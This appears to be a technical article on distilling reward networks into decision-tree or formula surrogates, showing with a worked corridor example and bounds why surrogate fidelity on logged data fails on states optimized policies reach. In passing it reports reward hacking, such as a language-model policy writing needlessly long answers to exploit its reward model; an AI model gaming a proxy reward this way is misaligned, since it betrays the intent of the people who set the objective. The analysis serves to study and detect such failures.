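# Disagreement between a reward network and its surrogate on states reached by optimized policies

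## Reward networks, their surrogates and the data used to compare them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores what the agent does. In chess or an Atari game, the rules supply it. Nobody knows how to write a satisfactory formula for driving a car, so engineers train a neural network on human judgements, called a *reward network* (R), and use its output as the reward.

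Neural networks are hard to interpret, so researchers who want to know what the reward network R rewards can fit a much simpler model to its outputs, such as a decision tree with a dozen branches or a one-line formula. This simpler model is the *surrogate*, S. A good surrogate gives nearly the same scores as R on the available recorded behaviour. It may not do so once an agent has trained hard to maximize either model, because training can take the agent into situations that are rare in the records.

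### The basic terms, in one task

In CartPole, a standard practice problem, a cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole from falling. Under the usual limits, which Kalra and Brown (2023) give in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the middle of the track.

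The *state* is what the agent observes at one moment, here the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The *action* is a push left or right. After each push, the physics of the cart determines the next state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if both limits hold and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. Running a policy in the environment produces a *rollout*, or trajectory, which is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

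The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, keeping the pole up for 200 steps gives a return of about 87 instead of 200. A learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Policies also differ in where they spend their time. If the clock keeps running after a fall, a policy that pushes at random mostly visits states with the pole down and the cart near the middle. A skilled policy keeps the pole up and may wander a long way along the track. The *occupancy distribution* d^π puts numbers on this. It is the discounted share of time that policy π spends in each state:

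d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ is there only to make the shares add up to one.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The designers of CartPole know its reward exactly, which makes it a *ground-truth reward*. Designers of harder tasks usually have a goal but no formula for it. A common solution is to show people two trajectories at a time and ask which is better. According to experiments cited in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), people find this easier than giving absolute scores, and their answers vary less. One reason is that they don't have to keep a fixed scale in mind.

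The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. R assigns a number to every step of trajectory i, and the sum of these is G_i. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory j to trajectory i as

P(j ≻ i) = 1 / (1 + exp((G_i − G_j) / β))

The probability is one half when the total rewards are equal and approaches one as j's lead grows. A higher temperature β makes the judge noisier. With a lead of 2 points, the judge prefers j 88 percent of the time at β = 1 and 62 percent of the time at β = 4.

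To train R, a program computes this probability for every labelled pair and sums −log P, where P is the probability assigned to the trajectory the person preferred. A pair adds 0.13 to the total if the model assigned 88 percent to the preferred trajectory, and would add 2.13 if the person had chosen the other one. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total.

These labels constrain R loosely. People judge whole trajectories, so no label gives the value of a single state, and many ways of dividing a trajectory's total reward among its steps fit the same labels. The pairs also come from whatever trajectories the researchers had. R still returns a number for a state unlike any in those trajectories, but no comparison has tested that number.

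Comparisons are only one source of training data for reward networks. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward under which demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted their networks directly to the known rewards of simple games. In many experiments, a program replaces the human judge. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, generated preference labels from a ground-truth reward, which let them check what the network had got wrong.

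### Surrogates and distillation

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses reward trees, in which each test compares one coordinate of the state or action with a threshold (is the pole's angle at least 12 degrees?) and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a single number. The tests divide the space of states and actions into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, one box per leaf. The CartPole reward suits this form well because it needs only two tests on the angle and two on the position, which makes five leaves. Most rewards of practical interest fit less well, and a small tree then approximates a smooth function with a few constant values.

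*Distillation* is the procedure that produces such a tree from R:

1. Collect states. These are usually *logged data*, meaning demonstrations, old rollouts or the trajectories that people compared. The symbol μ stands for their distribution.
2. Run R on every collected state and store the output as that state's label. This step needs no human judgement, so labels are nearly free.
3. Fit S to the labelled states, under a limit on its size.

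The standard algorithm for fitting a tree (CART) tries many coordinates and thresholds, keeps the split that makes the labels within each side most alike, and repeats this inside each part. Each leaf then gets the average of R over the logged states in its box. A pruning pass often follows and merges leaves that contribute little. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), where the trees come from policy networks, measures readability by the number of leaves, which is crude but easy to compute.

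The makers of S normally set aside some of the logged states and compare S with R on them. The result is the surrogate's *logged fidelity*. One common version is the average of (S(s) − R(s))² over states drawn from μ, where a lower value means a closer match.

For an unlogged state, a tree returns the constant of the leaf whose box contains that state, however far the state is from the data used to compute the constant. Suppose the logged carts never went more than 1.8 units to the right, and one leaf covers every position above 1.5. The leaf's constant is the average of R over the logged positions between 1.5 and 1.8. A cart at 2.6, already past the limit, gets the same value. R will generally return a different value at 2.6, which is also an extrapolation.

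Formulas extrapolate differently. *Symbolic regression* is a search for an algebraic expression that fits a table of inputs and outputs, and *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* applies it to tables of states and rewards. The search program, AI Feynman, returns several formulas that trade accuracy against complexity, and a human experimenter picks one and may edit it. In a task where a point moves through a maze and the reward is minus its distance to the goal, the program found the exact formula. Where the true reward was e^(−distance), it returned

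0.1 · e^(cos(x₀ − x₂) + cos(x₁ − x₃))

in which (x₀, x₁) is the position of the agent and (x₂, x₃) that of the goal. On a million randomly sampled inputs the errors clustered near zero, and agents learned to navigate more efficiently on the recovered formula than on the true one. A cosine repeats, however. An agent 2π units from the goal along one axis (about 6.3) earns exactly what it would earn at the goal, and a low average error gives no warning of this if the test inputs lie closer in. The rewards in these tables came from the environment or from human labellers, so the formula is a close relative of a surrogate and not an instance of one. With R's outputs in the reward column, the same method would be distillation.

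Inverse reinforcement learning can also yield a symbolic reward. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) represents the reward as a small state diagram whose arrows carry conditions and reward symbols. Designers specify the diagram, and the method infers values for the symbols from expert demonstrations. The reward itself is therefore readable, whereas a distilled tree is a readable approximation, with some error, of an existing network.

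### Three trees with different origins

The literature contains three kinds of decision tree that look much the same in a figure but need different standards of evaluation.

A decision tree distilled from a reward network R is meant to match R, so any difference between them is an error in the tree. Russell and Santos published an example in 2019. As Michaud and colleagues describe it, the method fits decision trees to a given reward function, then ranks the input features by their importance across all states and, separately, around single states. Russell and Santos hold that if the two rankings correlate well, one may trust the features as an explanation of the reward. This criterion compares two explanations with each other and does not measure how far the tree differs from R in the states that a trained policy visits. Michaud and colleagues preferred to examine the network itself because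 it may contain failure modes that a simplified model leaves out. Jenner and Gleave make the related point that the simple model will usually not be equivalent to the original.

A tree learned directly from preferences involves no reward network R, so it can be wrong about what people want but not unfaithful to R. Bewley and Lecue introduced the method and Bewley and colleagues refined it. Their program first estimates a return for each whole trajectory from the preference comparisons. It gives each leaf an average of the trajectories' per-step returns, weighted by the time each trajectory spends in the leaf. If a leaf contains 30 steps from a trajectory that averages 0.9 per step and 10 steps from one that averages 0.1, its constant is 0.7. The program adds the splits that most reduce the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, and prunes at the end. The resulting trees have about 20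 leaves and were broadly competitive with neural networks on simulated aircraft tasks. Kalra and Brown train soft trees by gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, on tasks that include CartPole. All these trees are judged against human preferences, or against the ground-truth reward where there is one.

A tree distilled from a policy imitates behaviour, and its leaves hold actions instead of rewards. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits one with DAgger, an algorithm that repeatedly samples states from both the original agent and the current tree and adds them to the training set. The natural score for such a tree is action agreement, the share of states in which it picks the same action as the policy. *ReShap* (2026) reports this for decision trees and two simpler regression models. Errors in a policy tree affect behaviour as soon as the tree controls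 the agent, whereas errors in a reward tree affect it only after someone trains a policy on that tree.

### Why people want a readable reward

Michaud and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to drive by watching people. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a person brakes, so the learned reward may favour braking when the light is on, even though the light doesn't cause the person to brake. A policy trained on that reward would probably be unsafe. An engineer who finds the indicator light near the top of a distilled tree can catch the mistake before anyone trains a policy.

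Engineers could instead train a policy on R and watch what it does. Jenner and Gleave object that this takes a lot of computation in complex environments and that the results are hard to interpret, since either the reward or the training procedure may be responsible for a poor one. Examining the reward may also be useful even when the policy performs well. Kalra and Brown argue that a policy is tied to the physics and actions it was trained with, while understanding the reward can help predict what an agent would do with a different body or in a different environment.

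Trees can also help with debugging. With a tree learned from preferences, a developer can trace a strange prediction back to the individual comparisons behind it, as *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) points out. A distilled tree's predictions can be traced only to the outputs of R. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that interpretable forms of a reward can reduce performance, and instead explains the trained network as it stands.

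A surrogate S can be used in two ways. People may read S while the agent trains on the reward network R, in which case the relevant states are those reached by the *network-optimal policy* π_R, the policy trained to maximize R. Or S may replace R as the training signal, in which case the relevant states are those reached by the *surrogate-optimal policy* π_S. Either set of states may differ from the logged data used to validate S. Few published experiments test whether a surrogate distilled from a reward network still represents it accurately on the states an optimized policy reaches, so much of the evidence has to come from reward trees learned from preferences, reward networks reused to train new agents, and trees distilled from policies.

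## Agreement depends on which states are sampled

A score for how well a surrogate S matches a reward network R also depends on the states used to compare them. Reports often give the score without the states. The same surrogate can score 0.98 on one set of states and below zero on another, and both scores can be correct.

### Fidelity over a stated distribution

Let D be any distribution over states. The plainest measure of disagreement over D is the mean absolute error, in the same units as the reward:

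MAE_D(S, R) = average of |S(s) − R(s)| over states s drawn from D

Many papers report R² instead. (This R is a statistician's symbol and has nothing to do with the reward network.)

R²_D(S, R) = 1 − (average of (S(s) − R(s))² over D) / (variance of R(s) over D)

A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate that always returns the average of R scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Because D enters the formula twice, R² can fall either because the errors grow or because R varies less over the sampled states.

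Logged fidelity is the case D = μ. *On-policy fidelity* is the same score with D = d^π. Each policy has its own occupancy distribution, so an on-policy score is hard to interpret unless the policy is named.

Fidelity depends on D, the distribution the inputs are drawn from, but the usual notation makes this easy to forget. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla et al., 2020) uses a 1995 definition, in which fidelity is the probability that the simple model and the neural network give the same answer on an input X. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019), which examines a method for explaining one prediction at a time, is more explicit and defines fidelity "with respect to a specific set of instances".

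Dahlin and colleagues distilled policies, and their experiment shows how much the choice of test states matters. In Mountain Car, a car too weak to climb a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. They recorded a trained network over 1,500 episodes, balanced the records so that each of the three actions appeared equally often, and fitted trees of depth 2 to 9. They then compared the trees with the network on a uniform grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities, where states the network never visits count as much as those it passes through in every episode. Among the ordinary trees, deeper ones agreed with the network more often on this grid. A second test started each controller from 400 points spread over the state space and compared its returns with the network's. By this measure, the same trees got slightly worse with depth.

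In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) compared two reward functions for a task in which a point must travel around a wall to reach a goal. One was the true reward, and the other, called Mirage, was identical except near one distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. They measured the distance between the two on different rollouts, using a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores certain differences with no effect on optimal behaviour. On an expert's rollouts the distance was 0.00005, the same as when they compared the true reward with itself, so checking Mirage only on those rollouts would not have revealed the problem. On a random policy's rollouts it was 0.017. On a mixture of the two it was 0.397, because the expert's actions often carried the point around the wall and the random ones made it stray from the goal. Policies trained on Mirage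 averaged −30.4 per episode under the true reward, against −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward itself.

The effect also appears in ordinary data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on California housing data, using only the middle 80 percent of incomes, and compared it with a linear model that imitated it. The R² between the two was about 0.65 in that middle group and 0.289 in the poorest tenth. (Eshbaugh leaves open whether each group got its own refitted linear model, so part of the drop may have another cause.) In the richest tenth the R² stayed near 0.65, although the network's errors grew so much there that the linear model predicted the data better than the network did. This is possible because fidelity compares S only with R, not with the ground truth.

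In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), the researchers fitted explanations to a network on synthetic data, then altered the correlations between the inputs and measured the percentage by which fidelity fell. Explanations designed to withstand such shifts lost less than 10 percent of their fidelity, and those from three standard methods lost more.

### From a gap per step to a gap in return

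On-policy fidelity matters because it ties directly to return. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π when R supplies the rewards:

J_R(π) = Σ γ^t E[R(s_t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

J_S(π) is the same sum with S in place of R. Once π is fixed, it visits the same states whichever model does the scoring, so the two sums can be subtracted term by term:

J_S(π) − J_R(π) = Σ γ^t E[S(s_t) − R(s_t)]

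The expectation at step t is itself a sum over states, in which each state s contributes P(s_t = s) × (S(s) − R(s)). Now collect the terms by state instead of by time. The weight on state s becomes Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), and by the definition of the occupancy distribution this equals d^π(s) / (1 − γ). Therefore

J_S(π) − J_R(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × average of S(s) − R(s) over states s drawn from d^π

The average on the right is the *on-policy gap*. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 100, so a surrogate that overestimates the reward by 0.05 per step overestimates the policy's return by 5.

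This identity is exact for any policy and any two bounded reward functions. If the reward also depends on the action and the next state, the same steps work with transitions in place of states. The logged distribution μ doesn't appear in the identity, so a fidelity score measured on the log limits the gap in return only to the extent that the log covers the states π visits. The next section gives a coverage bound that makes this precise.

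The on-policy gap keeps its sign, whereas the usual fidelity scores average absolute or squared errors. If S is 1 too high in half of the states a policy visits and 1 too low in the other half, the gap is zero and S gives the correct return, although it is wrong in every state visited. Reporting the mean absolute error under d^π next to the gap is therefore useful. A large gap can also be harmless. If S equals R plus 1 in every state, the gap is 1 for every policy, but in a task that never ends S ranks all policies exactly as R does.

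Action agreement between a tree and a policy has no comparable identity. A wrong action changes the states that follow it, and some wrong actions lower the return far more than others. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives two examples from Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression matched its network's action 82.9 percent of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its network only 54.7 percent of the time but slightly outscored it.

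### What a held-out split tests

Researchers can check a surrogate on states from the logged data used to fit it, from logged data held out of the fitting, from rollouts of π_R (the policy trained on the network), or from rollouts of π_S (the policy trained on the surrogate). Published work mostly uses the held-out data.

A held-out test catches overfitting. If a tree has so many leaves that it memorizes quirks of its sample, its error will be higher on unused states than on the states used for fitting. But a random split produces two samples from the same μ. If the log has almost no states with the cart more than 1.8 units from the middle of the track, the held-out part has almost none either. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would leave such states just as rare.

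The nearest recent case of a distilled network that outputs a score comes from essay grading. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes random forests (collections of many decision trees) fitted to a neural network's grades, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.95 on held-out essays, depending on the essay prompt and the trait graded. The forests leave 5 to 19 percent of the variance in the network's grades unexplained, and the paper treats fidelity as a precondition for interpreting a surrogate. None of these R² values was measured on essays written to get a high grade from the network.

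Language models trained on a learned reward do produce such text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a policy that writes needlessly long answers because its reward model learned to associate length with quality. It calls this problem the *reward-model generalization gap*, the difference between how well a reward model predicts human preferences on its training distribution and on the outputs of the optimized policy. This gap concerns a learned reward and people rather than S and R, but in both cases a score from one distribution is used in place of a score from another.

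In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) study drones that cooperate to reach three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. They used 100,000 recorded decisions to fit a decision tree of about 1,800 leaves to each drone's neural policy. On 20,000 held-out decisions, the trees chose the network's action 97.9 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered in particular states, with 68 percent occurring where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range and only 7 percent in states close to a collision.

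Farooq and Iqbal prove that the probability of an accident under the network is at most the probability under the tree plus the error rate times the number of steps. With a 2.1 percent error rate and 200 steps, the added term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, so the bound is above 1 and therefore useless. They also ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the outcomes with those calculated from the trees. Collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of episodes under the networks and 0.3 percent under the trees. The chance of reaching all three targets was 48.2 percent under the networks and 43.8 percent under the trees. The 97.9 percent agreement rate could not have been used to predict which of these results would match closely and which would differ by more than four points.

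Policy distillation has an advantage here because the log often consists of the network's own episodes, as in the Mountain Car experiment, so the held-out part is a sample of the network's rollouts. The tree's rollouts can still look different. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a decision tree with a neural controller for balancing a pole. On the same recorded states, the tree's forces rose and fell with the controller's. When the tree controlled the pole itself, it flipped rapidly between strong pushes where the neural controller had made fine adjustments. The pole stayed up, so the damage was slight. Comparing the two one recorded state at a time couldn't have shown the flipping, because it is a pattern over time.

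Researchers who distil policies have responded by changing the distribution of states over which they measure error. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the goal of such methods as minimizing average loss over the states that the policy visits when it is run. It also describes the common practice of letting student and teacher share control while trajectories are recorded. DAgger, which *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses, serves the same purpose.

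The held-out test is even weaker for reward networks, because the held-out part of the log normally contains no samples from π_R or π_S. Training π_R requires a finished R, and training π_S requires a finished S, so the log used to build both models normally predates both policies. Some teams collect new comparisons while a policy trains, so their logs include rollouts of earlier policies.

### A corridor, worked through

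A small example shows how far apart the scores can be. An agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. At each step it can go forward, go back or stay. With probability 0.1 it slips and moves back one cell, whatever action it chose. Walls at both ends stop it from going further.

The reward network R returns 0 in cells 0 to 5, 1 in cells 6 and 7, and −1 in cells 8 to 10. Of the 10,000 states in the log, 8,000 are in cells 0 to 5, 1,990 are in cells 6 and 7, and 10 are in cells 8 to 10.

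Fit a tree with a single split to these data. The best place for it is between cells 5 and 6. The left leaf gets the average of 8,000 zeros, which is 0. The right leaf gets

(1,990 × 1 + 10 × (−1)) / 2,000 = 0.99

So S is 0 up to cell 5 and 0.99 from cell 6 on. It is exactly right on 8,000 logged states, off by 0.01 on 1,990 and off by 1.99 on 10. The absolute errors add up to 19.9 + 19.9 = 39.8, so the mean absolute error is 39.8 / 10,000 = 0.00398.

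For R², the squared errors add up to 1,990 × 0.0001 + 10 × 3.9601 = 39.8, so the mean squared error is also 0.00398. Over the log, R has a mean of 0.198 and a mean square of 0.2, so its variance is 0.2 − 0.198² = 0.1608. Therefore, R² = 1 − 0.00398 / 0.1608 ≈ 0.975.

A second split between cells 7 and 8 would make the tree perfect, but it would create a leaf with 10 states. A common safeguard against overfitting is to forbid leaves that hold less than, say, 1 percent of the data.

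A held-out test wouldn't reveal the problem. If an engineer sets aside 2,000 states at random, about two will come from cells 8 to 10, and the held-out error will be close to 0.004. If all ten states from those cells happened to be held out, which is very unlikely, the tree would predict 1 from cell 6 on, and its held-out error would still be only 10 × 2 / 2,000 = 0.01.

S gives every cell from 6 to 10 a reward of 0.99, so a policy trained on S only has to avoid slipping back into cell 5. One slip is enough to get there from cell 6, but from cell 10 it takes five more slips than forward moves, so the best policy always goes forward and ends up at the far wall. In the long run it spends 88.9 percent of its steps in cell 10, 9.9 percent in cell 9 and 1.1 percent in cell 8. Each cell gets one ninth of the share of the cell in front of it because the agent moves forward nine times as often as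 it slips. S exceeds R by 0.99 − (−1) = 1.99 in all three cells, so the on-policy gap over all of π_S's steps is about 1.99.

With γ = 0.99, once π_S has settled there, its expected return is about 99 under S and about −100 under R. The difference of 199 is 100 times the gap, which matches the identity.

The policy trained on R goes forward to cell 7 and chooses to stay there. When it slips to cell 6, it goes forward again. It spends 98.8 percent of its steps in cells 6 and 7, where S is 0.01 too low, and the rest in earlier cells, where S is exact. It never enters cells 8 to 10.

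| States drawn from | Share in cells 8–10 | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.975 |
| Held-out part of the log | about 0.1% | about 0.004 | about 0.975 |
| Rollouts of π_R | 0% | 0.010 | 0.992 |
| Rollouts of π_S | 99.9% | 1.99 | about −730 |

The surrogate has a higher R² on rollouts of π_R than on the log. Its R² on rollouts of π_S is extremely negative because R is almost constant over the cells π_S visits, so the formula divides by a variance of about 0.005. Optimized policies often stay where the reward hardly varies, so on-policy scores should include the plain average error.

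### Whose rollouts to use

The corridor suggests checking S on the rollouts of π_S, and the identity explains why. The regret of π_S under R is the return lost by following it instead of π_R. Add and subtract each policy's return under S:

J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_S) = [J_R(π_R) − J_S(π_R)] + [J_S(π_R) − J_S(π_S)] + [J_S(π_S) − J_R(π_S)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher return under S than π_S. The identity turns the other two brackets into on-policy gaps, so

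regret ≤ (gap under π_S − gap under π_R) / (1 − γ)

In the corridor the gap is 1.987 under π_S and −0.010 under π_R, which bounds the regret at 1.997 per step. The true figure is 1.985, and nearly all of the bound comes from π_S. What π_S gains in exchange is tiny: 0.012 per step under S. (In practice training may stop short of the best policy for S, and the middle bracket can then be slightly positive.)

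So if S will replace R as the training signal, the rollouts of π_S should be collected first. They are also needed when people only read S and the agent trains on R. S is almost perfect on the rollouts of π_R, but someone who reads this tree will expect the agent to walk to the end of the corridor, and it stops at cell 7. It stops there because of the −1 in cell 8, a state it never enters, so its rollouts contain no sign of the penalty. Mirage went undetected on the expert's rollouts for the same reason. The rollouts of π_S show what a reader of the tree would expect the agent to do, and R's scores on them show where that expectation is wrong.

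Rollouts of π_R are needed to find the opposite error, where S is too low. Suppose the corridor is changed so that R is 3 in cell 0, and ten of the 8,000 logged states on the left lie in that cell. The best single split is still between cells 5 and 6, and the left leaf's value becomes 30 / 8,000 = 0.00375. Starting from the middle, π_R now walks to cell 0 and stays there for a reward of 3 per step, which gives a gap of about −3. π_S still heads for cell 10 and almost never comes near cell 0, so its rollouts reveal the error at that end of the corridor but not this one.

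## Why optimization reaches the states where the models differ

In the corridor, the policy trained on S walks straight into the three cells where S is wrong. That could be bad luck in one invented example. A general argument for expecting it elsewhere has three premises:

1. S is wrong in some states that a policy can reach.
2. Training on S pushes the policy towards states that S scores highly.
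3. Overestimated states are more common among the states S scores highly than among states in general.

If all three hold, the surrogate-optimal policy π_S meets more overestimates than the logged data contain, and its on-policy gap is positive.

A small surrogate almost always has errors; for example, a tree with 20 leaves can output only 20 different values. An error in a state that no policy can reach does no harm, because it never enters a return. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores, although training may stop early and the physics of the task limits where the agent can go. The claim about overestimates is statistical and can fail.

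### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose R scores 100 options at exactly 0, and S scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each of S's scores is unbiased, but an optimizer picks the option with the highest one. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen option's score is on average about 0.25 too high.

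*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for people who compare the estimated values of several decisions. With three equally good options and errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. With errors of standard deviation 0.1, it averages 0.25 for 100 options, 0.39 for 10,000 and 0.49 for a million.

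Real options differ in value, which weakens the effect. When Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in their figures, they still found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where S equals R plus independent noise with mean zero and both are normally distributed. If m is the average of R, then among states with score s

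average of R = m + (s − m) × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(noise))

If R has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.5, R accounts for 0.8 of the variance in S, and a state that S scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1.6 points above average under R. If the noise is 0.1, the expected value is 1.98 points. In both cases a higher S still means a higher R on average, though by less than S indicates. Selection among noisy scores therefore explains why S overestimates the return of π_S, but not why π_S would do worse under R the longer it trains. That happens only if the relation between S and R changes in the states the policy reaches.

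A distilled tree does not fit the noise model anyway. Because its leaves hold averages of R, the errors inside every leaf, including the highest one, cancel exactly on the data used for fitting. Choosing the highest leaf would cause no overestimate if the policy visited the states inside it in the same proportions as the log. (Leaves with few logged states are an exception, because the highest of many small averages is usually high partly by luck.)

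But optimizing S does not preserve those proportions. S is constant inside the leaf, so the policy settles wherever it can most easily stay there, which in the corridor is the far wall. R at the wall could be higher or lower than its average over the leaf. Lower seems more likely, because the leaf covers the part of the log where R's scores are best, but a particular network may well not follow this tendency.

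The errors may also be correlated, and several kinds of correlation make the effect smaller. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a uniform error can't make optimization systematically lower the true reward. Neighbouring states may share an error. If the 100 options fall into five groups of 20 that each share one error, the optimizer chooses among five draws of the error instead of 100, and the expected overestimate drops from 0.25 to 0.12.

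An agent also chooses among policies, and a policy's return averages the errors of all the states it visits. If each of 100 policies divides its time equally among 100 states of its own, and the errors are independent, the average error per policy has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the best policy's score is only 0.025 too high per step. The overestimate is largest when the agent can stay in one place and collect the same error at every step, as in the corridor. Balancing and parking tasks allow this, and an agent racing around a track can do something similar if it finds a small loop to repeat.

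### The coverage bound

The selection argument gives a tendency. The logged data also give a firm upper limit on the error, by a short derivation. The mean absolute error under a policy π is

Σ d^π(s) × |S(s) − R(s)|, summed over all states s

Multiply and divide each term by μ(s), the probability of s in the logged data:

Σ μ(s) × [d^π(s) / μ(s)] × |S(s) − R(s)|

Let C be the largest value of the ratio d^π(s) / μ(s) in any state. Putting C in place of every ratio can only make the sum larger, so

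MAE under d^π ≤ C × MAE under μ

By the identity from the previous section, the policy's returns under S and R differ by at most C × MAE_μ / (1 − γ). With a logged error of 0.01, C = 5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 5 points of return.

The ratio comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from recorded data alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it by its usual name, the *concentrability coefficient* of a policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a value near 1 for the optimal policy means the data come from something close to an expert, so imitating the data may be enough. For a surrogate, a value near 1 means that its fidelity on the logged data nearly holds on the states the policy reaches.

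In the corridor, S and R are both constant over cells 8 to 10, so those cells can be treated as one region. The region has a probability of 0.001 in the log. Its probability under any policy is at most 1, so the ratio of the two is at most 1,000. π_S comes close to that limit because it spends 99.9 percent of its steps there. Multiplying the logged error of 0.00398 by 1,000 gives a bound of 3.98. The actual error under π_S is about 1.99.

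The bound is twice the true value because it covers the worst case, in which all the logged error lies in the region with the highest ratio. Here half of it lies in cells 6 and 7. A version with squared errors is tighter:

MAE under d^π ≤ √(A × mean squared error under μ)

where A is the average of d^π / μ over the states π visits. (This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) For π_S, A is about 997, and √(997 × 0.00398) is 1.99, almost exactly the true error. Squaring helps because the ten badly wrong states make up nearly all of the squared error.

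The bound holds however the errors are arranged, even if they are correlated. But a large C does not imply a large error, since S may be right in states the log rarely contains. If π visits a state that has zero probability under μ, C is infinite and the bound allows any error. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same rewriting for a proxy reward and an unknown true one, and likewise find that no constraint stops the true reward from being arbitrarily bad in states the reference policy never visits.

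The bound also requires a known policy, but d^π for π_S is unknown until someone trains on S, so the safe course is to use a value of C that holds for every policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a much stronger assumption, because the data must then explore the whole space. Ordinary logs don't explore the whole space, so they don't satisfy this assumption.

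Even for a known policy, C is hard to estimate from a finite sample. If 10,000 independent logged states include none from some region, then with 95 percent confidence the region's probability under μ could still be as high as about 0.0003. A policy that visits only that region has a ratio of at least 3,300, and possibly an infinite one. Logged states from the same trajectory are correlated, so a real log of 10,000 states gives a looser upper bound on the region's probability.

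### What trees and networks return outside the data

Outside the logged data, the form of each model matters more than its fidelity score. A distilled tree can return only averages of logged scores, so its output stays between the lowest and highest scores R gave in the log. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) uses the same property to explain why random forests fail outside the range of their training data. In its example, forests trained on earlier years' corn yields did no better than linear regression at forecasting the next year's yields.

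This has two effects on a policy trained on S. First, no state can give it more reward than the highest leaf, so it has no incentive to leave the data in search of ever higher scores. Second, every state in the highest leaf gets the same reward, so the task's dynamics and accidents of training determine where in the leaf the agent settles. If the leaf's box is open on one side, as the leaf for every cart position above 1.5 was, it extends to the end of the track. Two training runs with different random seeds may then finish at different ends of the leaf, with equal returns under S and very different returns under R.

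Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is linear within each of many regions, and the outermost regions extend without limit. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin once the input leaves the training range. The network extrapolates well if the true function is also linear, but otherwise its output still continues with the slope it had at the edge of the data.

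Suppose R gives a reward of 1 to a cart at 1.8 units, the furthest logged position, and R's outermost linear piece rises by 0.3 per unit. R then gives 1.24 at 2.6 units and 3.46 at 10 units. If the track is long enough and the simulator doesn't stop the cart, the policy trained on R keeps driving right. The tree S returns the same leaf constant, say 0.97, all the way. At 10 units S is 2.49 below R, and the gap grows as the cart continues.

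Rollouts of π_R reveal where S underestimates R, and rollouts of π_S reveal where S overestimates it. Some of the increases in R that π_R finds are spurious, and researchers have found such spurious rewards by retraining agents on frozen reward networks. For π_S, the plateau limits S but not the size of its error, because R's outermost linear piece may slope down indefinitely.

Other units do not remove the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network of GELU units, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit goes flat on one side and linear on the other. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends clipping or normalizing the output of R for stability and to prevent unbounded returns. A clipped network has plateaus at the clipping limits, but they lie in different places from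 the tree's plateaus.

### Students optimized against their teachers

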